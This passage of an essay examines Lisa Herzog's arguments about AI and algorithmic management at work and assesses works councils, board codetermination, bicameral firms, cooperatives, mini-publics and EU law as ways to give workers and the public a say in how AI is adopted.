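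Software that sorts job applications lacks all three. It reduces each applicant to a set of data points. It is built on the assumption that whatever marked out good employees in the past will do so again, so it repeats old discrimination unless someone corrects the data. Applicants cannot reason with it and can only guess which words will help them.

Herzog's most persuasive example is a team of public officials who meet daily to discuss and assign cases. An allocation system might assign the cases faster, but without the meeting the officials would have no regular occasion to ask whether they are pursuing the right goals. One such system does little damage, but Herzog fears "algorithm creep", in which many choices that each seem harmless add up to a large loss. She expects it to affect the middle and lower ranks, while executives continue to meet.

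Herzog thinks algorithms suit decisions that have an agreed goal and clear criteria of success. She hopes they could free people's time for decisions that lack these.

Parts of the article are out of date. Herzog described AI as limited to single domains, and her example was a recipe program that could not realize that your friends would rather order pizza and talk about their relationship problems. A present-day chatbot that knows about the problems can suggest that. One can also argue with a chatbot, although the employer decides whether the argument changes anything. The point about the officials still holds, because people who stop meeting get no practice in deciding together, however good the software is. But this argument is a form of the spillover thesis, and Lazar, who shares the worry, calls the evidence for that thesis inconclusive.

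Boston Review (2024) objected to an argument similar to Herzog's, by the political theorist Josh Simons, on the grounds that treating machine learning as a unique threat to democracy may hide the real dangers. Herzog partly agrees, since she writes that competitive pressure and managerial ideology also reduce room for discussion. Assembly lines left workers little time to make judgments together long before computers did.

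### Lost meaning and work for customers

In *AI, proofing, and the meaning of what we do*, Herzog (2025) describes checking the proofs of an article in a publisher's online system. She used to regard proofing as a last act of care for a text. The new system interrupted her with queries, some apparently AI-generated, and prompted her to fill in fields she could not change.

Herzog explains her frustration with a psychological theory from the 1980s. According to the theory, people prefer to describe their actions by their larger purpose, such as polishing an article, and switch to smaller descriptions, such as replacing a word, when something gets in the way. In one experiment, people who drank coffee from an unwieldy half-kilo cup described the action in more basic terms than people with a normal cup. Herzog looked for attempts to replicate this research and found none, and she admits that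 her own experience is a sample of one.

Herzog argues that designers could have built the system to support an author's sense of purpose, but the publisher chose one that cuts the task into fragments. She calls this "Taylorism of the worst form", after the engineer Frederick Taylor, who divided factory work into small, closely supervised steps. An academic puts up with it for an afternoon, but Herzog fears that this kind of work will fill the whole day for people managed by algorithms. She says she is not against technology, but wants workers "to have a say in how AI gets used in their work".

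A year later, Herzog (2026), in *AI and the reshuffling of labor*, also considered work done by customers. At a castle garden in Normandy, the ticket seller asked her and her husband to check a new German leaflet, in which an AI translation had turned a lookout point into a "point of view". They enjoyed correcting it until he remarked that they were probably robbing a local translator of a job. Herzog argues that companies can break up jobs and pass some of the tasks to customers, which makes the service cheaper even though nobody has done less work. According to Spencer, Acemoglu and Johnson make the same criticism of self-service checkouts. Such tasks can also be much less enjoyable than correcting the leaflet. At a post office, Herzog saw an elderly man who had spent hours on automated phone lines trying to get a mistake corrected.

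Herzog expects the number of bad jobs to grow and the gap between good and bad jobs to widen, because employers introduce AI where they hold most of the power. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, compare two clerical jobs that computers changed. Accounting clerks' wages rose by 39 percent while their employment fell by 32 percent. Inventory clerks' wages fell by 13 percent while their employment grew by 175 percent. The diverging wages and the growth of the worsening job fit Herzog's forecast quite well. But two occupations may not represent the whole labour market, and pay is only part of what makes a job good. The comparison also gives no evidence that bargaining power caused the difference.

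### What consumers gain

In the first reply to the 2026 essay, a commenter called John Q pointed out a weakness in its argument. AI may have taken a translator's job, he wrote, but without it there might have been no German leaflet. He thought there would surely be none in languages with only a few million speakers. Another commenter, SusanC, argued that there is a vast demand for translation at prices too low to hire a translator, and listed her own recent requests, including Ancient Greek and Mandarin. A third mentioned charities that advise immigrants. A rough translation may be far more useful to their clients than the leaflet was to a visitor who could have looked at the flowers without it.

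Herzog conceded that translation "is one area where there might be genuine benefits". She doubted only John Q's further hope that mass machine translation would create plenty of work for people to polish the results. A former translator in the same discussion warned that consumers may be late to notice the harm if cheap translation takes most of the market. Too few people will then make a living as skilled translators, and courts or hospitals may not find one when they need one.

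In the abstract of her TU Delft *Van Hasselt Lecture*, "Farewell to homo creans?", Herzog treats this as a conflict within each person. Uses of AI that benefit us as customers and investors may deny us our dignity as "creative, active agents who create value together". She blames theories of value in which workers are a cost rather than members of a community that produces value. The lecture examines how working with and under AI affects pedagogy, community, meaning and politics. The paper on villages is mostly about community, and the essay on proofs is mostly about meaning.

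The people who gain from a particular system are rarely the ones who lose from it, even though everyone who works is also a customer. The German visitors gain a leaflet, while the translator loses a commission. Workplace democracy would not have helped the translator either, because only the garden's employees would have had a vote, not local freelancers, and the employees had every reason to like the free version. Protecting people outside the firm requires legislation or collective agreements that cover a whole trade. So the consumer's objection is strongest against giving one group of workers a veto over a new service, and much weaker against giving them a say in how their own jobs change.

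### Competition and the cost of mistakes

A firm that debates a new system for six months may lose customers to a rival that installs it at once. If the rival can then cut its prices, workers at the slower firm may lose their jobs and, with them, their votes in the firm. A worker cooperative faces the same pressure. Workers who decide democratically might therefore order the same software that managers would have ordered.

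In the 2019 interview Herzog attributed much of the haste to fear of falling behind China, and said with a laugh that it benefits the consultants who tell firms what they urgently need. That may explain some foolish purchases, but it doesn't help a firm whose rival really has become cheaper. Common rules are a better answer, because no firm falls behind its competitors if a law slows them all equally. In Hipp's summary, Herzog answers the objection that the biggest companies escape national law by saying that the EU has 500 million inhabitants, most of them with money to spend. The EU has had about 450 million since Britain left, which is still too many customers for most companies to give up. But EU rules would leave European exporters exposed to faster rivals abroad.

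How much a firm loses by adopting a technology slowly depends on what the technology achieves. Acemoglu and Johnson describe much of AI as "so-so" automation, which replaces workers without raising productivity much. A firm risks little by adopting such a system slowly. The objection is strongest when the gain is large.

The owners' argument from risk also applies to technology. When a scheduling system fails, shareholders lose the purchase price and the manager who chose it may lose her job, while employees who voted for it still receive their wages. This argument is good in a firm with secure contracts, but weaker where the software itself shifts the risk to employees, as Hipp notes in her account of Herzog's book. An employer that can forecast demand precisely can call in only as many people as it needs, and those who stay at home on a slow day lose pay. The OECD survey also casts doubt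 on the claim that managers answer for their choices, since managers themselves complained of unclear accountability.

### Whether AI has brought progress that matters

In the 2026 essay, Herzog wrote that she was still waiting for cases where AI "would really bring progress to humanity, on dimensions that really matter". Cancer screening is one such case. In a Swedish randomized trial of about 106,000 women, which Gommers and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, radiologists who used AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent for pairs of radiologists without it, and had no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12 percent less common in the AI group, but this difference was not statistically significant. Interim results had shown that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent.

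This use of AI would meet Herzog's 2021 criteria, because everyone agrees on the goal and later diagnoses show whether a reading was right. Her doubt is more justified for the badly designed office and service systems in her essays than for AI as a whole.

Her argument about who should decide does not depend on that doubt. Workers have reason to keep out a useless system and to want a share of the gains from an excellent one. A hospital that saves nearly half of its radiologists' reading time can shorten waiting lists, give radiologists longer for difficult images or employ fewer of them. The trial cannot determine which it should do. But the size of the benefit does affect how much power staff should have, because patients have a stake too. It would be hard to defend giving radiologists a veto over the tool itself, but much easier to defend giving them a say in how the saved time is used.

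## Ways to give workers and citizens a say, and how well they work

In a footnote to her 2026 essay, Herzog describes another use of AI in hospitals. A union representative told her that AI transcripts can replace the notes nurses write of their conversations with patients. Herzog offers this as an example of a wider problem of employers expecting everything to go faster once AI is in use, and forgetting that simple tasks between hard ones give people a moment to rest.

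Suppose a hospital buys such a system, each nurse saves forty minutes a shift, and management adds two patients to every nurse's list. Some nurses will be glad to stop typing, but others will miss the only quiet part of the shift, and they still have to correct the transcripts. If the hospital has no employee representation, management alone decides whether to buy the system and who benefits from the time saved, and nurses who object can complain to the ward manager or look for another job.

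Herzog's handbook chapter discusses cooperatives, codetermination and bicameralism as ways to democratize work. It also distinguishes representative forms, in which workers elect people to act for them, from participatory ones, in which they take part themselves. Elsewhere she proposes mini-publics, a participatory form in which a small group, usually chosen by lot, hears evidence, deliberates and makes recommendations or decisions. These institutions would give the nurses very different amounts of power.

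### Works councils

In Germany, workers can elect a works council in any establishment with at least five employees, but it is up to them to start the process, so many workplaces have none. *Does Employee Representation Foster Workplace Democracy?* (Jirjahn and Kiess, 2024) reports that the councils' rights are strongest on matters such as payment methods, working hours and the monitoring of performance, and that on some issues they have an equal part in designing policy. They cannot call strikes, but they can take a dispute to an arbitration board or a labour court.

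The rule on monitoring matters most for AI. Under the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's agreement before introducing technical equipment that monitors employees' behaviour or performance. The courts apply this to any equipment capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. Since 2021 the Act has also explicitly required employers to inform the council when they plan to use AI, and a council that has to assess an AI system can call in an outside expert.

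A transcription system can record who spoke, when and for how long, so a works council at a private hospital could very probably insist on an agreement about its use. Public and church hospitals have staff bodies under separate rules. The agreement might keep the recordings out of appraisals and count correcting transcripts as working time. But the council has no comparable right over how many patients each nurse looks after. Its best hope is to trade consent to the software for a promise about workload.

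Such agreements are still rare. For *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace*, Krzywdzinski and Wotschack (2026) surveyed 385 German companies with works councils in 2024 and 440 in 2025. Four companies reported agreements specifically about AI in the first survey and 31 in the second. Management involves the council regularly in some companies, but in others it doesn't, and the two sides fight over how long pilot projects last, whether to bring in outside experts, and what the software may monitor.

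The survey also asked managers who saw productivity gains from AI how their companies used them. The most common answer, given by 82 percent, was improving products and eliminating errors. Seventy percent reported less overtime, 47 percent lower work intensity and 40 percent staff cuts. So the extra patients on the nurses' lists are not inevitable, though fewer than half of these managers said AI had made work less intense, and managers have reason to describe their own decisions favorably. Since every company in the survey had a works council, the figures cannot show whether the councils made any difference.

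Jirjahn and Kiess compared workplaces with and without works councils, using a 2022 survey of 1,267 employees in East Germany. Employees with a council were 17 percentage points more likely to say they could talk openly about works councils and unions without fear of disadvantages. They were also 7 points more likely to believe that colleagues can solve workplace problems best together. Among union members, these gaps were 45 and 34 points. But employees have to set up a council themselves, which is easier where people already speak openly and trust each other, so some of the differences may predate the council.

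An OECD working paper, *Exploring win‑win outcomes of algorithmic management*, describes an experiment on consultation in three German manufacturing firms. Researchers used a simulated algorithmic management system whose design could be changed to affect productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and works council representatives agreed on designs that they judged would keep the productivity gains and improve the jobs. Because the participants were judging a simulation and only three firms took part, Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) overstate the result when they write, in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, that consultation "preserved productivity gains while improving job quality". Still, the result counts against the assumption that any improvement for workers must reduce the firm's output.

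### Couriers with rights but little influence

A works council needs to understand a system before it can change how the system works. In *Algorithmic Management in the Food-Delivery Sector*, Wotschack, Hellbach and Butollo (2024) studied a large German delivery company through 14 interviews with 11 people, including managers, couriers and council members. The council was unusually active, going to court and using its right to call in an outside expert. But management was reluctant to explain how the app assigned orders, and some couriers resorted to using their own programming skills to work it out.

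When the council wanted the app to track couriers less often, its members could not tell whether this would bring the couriers worse orders. One said he knew his rights but was "poking around in the dark" about what to do with them.

The council's one effective power was to delay software updates, which the company needed constantly, by withholding consent. It used this power to press demands unrelated to algorithms, mainly over shifts, pay, bikes and the size of the delivery area. Wotschack and colleagues found no evidence that the company used the app to discipline slow couriers automatically, although they could not rule out informal use of the data. Some couriers preferred the app to a human supervisor. Codetermination over technology was therefore valuable to these workers mostly as leverage in negotiations over other issues.

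The right to consent also has gaps. In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court refused to let a works council stop employees' voluntary use of ChatGPT through private accounts, because the employer could not see what they did there. The ruling makes sense for a rule about surveillance, but it means that a technology can greatly change people's work without giving the council a veto.

### Seats on the board

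Works councils deal mainly with life in a particular workplace, while top management and the board set the company's strategy. In German companies with more than 2,000 employees, workers' representatives hold half the seats on the supervisory board, which appoints the top managers and approves some major decisions. But Ferreras (2023) points out in *Democratizing the Corporation* that the two sides are not equal, because the shareholders' side chooses the chair, who has the decisive vote.

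Suppose the company that owns the hospital puts an AI strategy, including the transcripts, to a German board of twenty. All ten investor representatives vote for it and all ten worker representatives vote against. If a second ballot is also tied, the chair casts an extra vote and the strategy passes by 11 to 10. In a bicameral firm, the investor and worker representatives would sit in separate chambers, and the same votes would defeat the strategy because the workers' chamber would reject it. Management would have to win over six of the ten worker representatives to pass it.

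The best evidence on board seats for workers comes from a change in German law. Until 1994, even small stock corporations had to give workers a third of the seats. A reform abolished this requirement for small corporations founded after August 1994 but kept it for older ones. In *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining compared companies founded shortly before and after the change. Worker representation had no effect on wages or on labour's share of income, and if anything it increased investment. This casts doubt on the warning that investors flee firms in which workers have a say.

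But workers with a third of the seats can't outvote a united majority, so the study is weak evidence of what a veto would do. Jäger, Schoefer and Shakked Noy reviewed the wider research in *What Does Codetermination Do?* (2022) and found zero or small positive effects on workers and firms. One of their explanations is that the existing laws give workers little authority. Board seats of the present kind do owners little harm partly because they change so little.

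### A second chamber

Ferreras supplies some details that the manifesto lacks. The shareholders' board would remain as one chamber, and the two chambers would normally meet together. A vote of no confidence could force top management out or require it to submit a new plan.

Her rule for who can vote would help with the fissured workplaces that worry Herzog. Subcontracted workers could vote in the firm that actually governs their work. A subcontracted hotel cleaner, for example, would vote at the hotel. A contractor who serves many firms would need a "home company" for voting.

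Ferreras answers the objection that two equal chambers would block each other by saying that both have an immediate interest in keeping the firm running. This is persuasive when the firm cannot pay its bills, but less so when the vote is about a new technology. If the vote on the transcripts fails, the hospital carries on with handwritten notes, which is what the workers' side wanted. Investors would then have to offer something in return for approval, such as shorter shifts or a guarantee against dismissals. Supporters would say that the veto is meant to force such concessions, but an investor might reasonably object to making them for every improvement and build the next hospital somewhere else.

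No existing system shows which of them is right. Ferreras writes that workers' representatives have the same weight as shareholders only in firms that workers own. She calls her design a "real utopia", the sociologist Erik Olin Wright's term for an ideal that people could build. The nearest German equivalent is in coal and steel, where a 1951 law puts a neutral member on the board to break ties.

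### Cooperatives

A worker cooperative has no investors' chamber to persuade. Its members elect the board and can remove it. If the hospital were a cooperative, its staff could reject the transcripts, or accept them and keep the forty minutes. The nurses might still be outvoted by the doctors, porters and accountants.

Cooperatives do better in business than sceptics expect. The economist Gabriel Burdín (2014) followed Uruguayan firms from 1997 to 2009 and found that worker-managed firms were 29 percent less likely to close in a given period than comparable conventional ones. In a study of French firms, Fathi Fakhfakh, Virginie Pérotin and Mónica Gago (2012) found cooperatives at least as productive as conventional firms in the same industries. Neither result shows that an average company would do as well if it became a cooperative, because people start cooperatives where they expect them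 to work, and those who join may be unusually committed.

Cooperatives are also rare. Ferreras thinks workers can buy out small firms but currently lack the money and managerial experience to take over larger ones. In large cooperatives, most members take part only by electing and monitoring representatives and by approving resolutions and reports. A nurse whose vote is one among thousands has little reason to study a software contract. Pek suggests mini-publics as a remedy in *Reconceptualizing and Improving Member Participation in Large Cooperatives*.

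### Mini-publics inside companies

To hold a mini-public on the transcripts, the hospital might choose twenty employees by lot, reserving places for each profession and for the night shift. They would have several paid days to hear from the supplier, the data protection officer and some patients, and then vote on a recommendation. Herzog argues for trying mini-publics in firms because they have already proved workable in politics, and she sees them as a step towards economic democracy.

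A lottery brings in people who would never stand for election to a works council. Given time, they might find an answer that a yes-or-no vote would miss. Perhaps the nurses want transcripts of routine admission interviews but no recordings of conversations with dying patients. But management can ignore the recommendation and add the two patients anyway, unless it has promised in advance to follow it. A mini-public would therefore be most useful alongside a works council, which could turn its recommendation into a binding agreement.

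Herzog's CV lists a project on the potential of mini-publics in companies, which ran from 2018 to 2022 in ForDemocracy, a research network funded by the state of Bavaria. The closest published evidence from that circle is *Islands of Deliberative Capacity in an Ocean of Authoritarian Control?* (2021) by Alexander Krüger of the Technical University of Munich, who organized a workshop with Herzog within the network. Krüger used sixteen in-depth interviews in six German firms to assess how well self-organised teams deliberate. These teams are not mini-publics, because their members are not drawn by lot and mostly discuss their own work. Sixteen interviews also cannot establish how common good deliberation is. The likely difficulty, as the title suggests, is that a team may talk freely about its own tasks while executives choose the software for everyone.

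### European law on workplace technology

Couriers and drivers who work through apps are often formally self-employed, so they have no works council. About 43 million people in the European Union work through apps, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). The Platform Work Directive of 2024 requires member states to presume, under certain conditions, that such workers are employees unless the platform proves otherwise.

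It also regulates the software. Adams-Prassl, Ferreras and colleagues explain in *Current AI Challenges to the Future(s) of Work* that workers gain the right to know how the system works and what its key parameters are, to have automated decisions explained, and to contest them. Workers' representatives will help monitor the system. The German delivery couriers lacked these rights in practice, though a platform that is reluctant to explain its app may be just as reluctant under a new law.

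Only four of the 27 member states met the deadline of 2 December 2026 for writing the directive into national law. Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, lists them as Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania. Germany's government, which missed the deadline, had confirmed in May that it was drafting a law. The upper house of parliament later urged it to present a bill in time and suggested making platforms employ their workers directly. Bronowicka and Kocher (2026), in *Employees without Employers*, support direct employment because delivery platforms in Germany use subcontractors. A courier who works for a subcontractor may have a works council and full rights, but only against an employer that does not control the app.

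The directive does not help the nurses, because a hospital is not a platform. Other EU laws cover them only in part. As Aloisi and De Stefano explain, data protection law restricts what an employer may do with personal data, but an employer can comply with it and still use a system that sets unreasonable targets. The EU's AI Act treats some AI systems used in employment as high-risk and requires oversight and transparency for them, but it leaves out management software that does not count as AI. An amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest, as *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026.

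The European Commission plans to fill these gaps with a Quality Jobs Act with a chapter on algorithmic management. At the end of November 2026, its executive vice-president Roxana Mînzatu hoped that the Commission would adopt the text in early December. Parliament and the member states must then agree before it becomes law. Aloisi and De Stefano want the law to require risk assessments before a system goes into use, and to keep employers responsible for software they buy from others. They also want collective bargaining over the design of systems, because workers who hear about a system shortly before it is installed cannot really influence it.

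Bargaining can work without a special law. The Hollywood writers' agreement, which Adams-Prassl and colleagues describe, lets writers use a chatbot if they find it helpful and requires studios to disclose when material they give a writer comes from AI. Such an agreement can also protect freelancers, but it depends on a union strong enough to win it, and few translators or couriers have one.

### Users of social media

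Some technologies govern people who are neither employees nor contractors. In 2020 Herzog, Severin Engelmann and Jens Grossklags proposed that users should take part in governing social media, and considered both the philosophical case and the technical means. Ferreras offers one possible argument. There are good reasons to count Facebook's users as "labor investors" too, because the company's value depends on what they post and its algorithms govern what they see. They would then belong in the workers' chamber, where billions of users would outvote the company's staff, so a separate chamber for users seems more sensible.

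From 2009 Facebook let users vote on changes to its policies, but the result was binding only if 30 percent of active users took part. In December 2012 it asked them whether to abolish this system. About 670,000 people voted, and about 88 percent of them wanted to keep it. Since Facebook had about a billion users, turnout was below a tenth of one percent, and the company abolished the votes. One possible explanation is that the threshold was too high, since no global vote was likely to reach it. Another is that most people do not want to spend time on a privacy policy. A mini-public of a few hundred users would avoid both problems, provided the company had to act on the group's conclusions.

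### When workers and the public disagree

Ferreras argues that customers and neighbours should influence the firm from outside, through consumer protection, environmental law and other public regulation, rather than have a seat in it. She adds that workers will often speak for them, because workers meet the customers and live nearby, and that firms can set up consultative bodies for other groups.

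However, workers and the public do not always want the same thing. In October 2024, dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts went on strike for three days over pay and automation, and later won a large pay rise and limits on automated equipment. Importers and shoppers, who would benefit from faster and cheaper ports, had no part in the negotiations and could only hope that the government would act for them.

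Social media could create a conflict between users and content moderators in which both are badly off. Adams-Prassl and colleagues describe moderators in Kenya whom a contractor for Meta, Facebook's owner, paid very little to look at an overwhelming number of disturbing images every day. If both groups had a vote, users might well demand that the company check more posts, and faster, while moderators would want fewer images and more breaks. Hiring more moderators on shorter shifts could satisfy both groups, but shareholders would have to pay for it, and a users' assembly without power over the budget could not force them to.

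Herzog wants political control of the economy as well as democracy inside firms, which suggests that laws would protect outsiders and workers would share in the remaining decisions. In the hospital, the staff cannot vote to remove a patient's right to refuse a recording. Nor should they be able to block transcripts if good evidence shows that handwritten notes lead to dangerous mistakes. It is harder to say whether the law or the staff should decide how many patients each nurse then sees, because the number affects the nurses' health, the patients' care and the length of the waiting list. A mini-public could include both patients and nurses, but the law would still have to specify whose decision is final.
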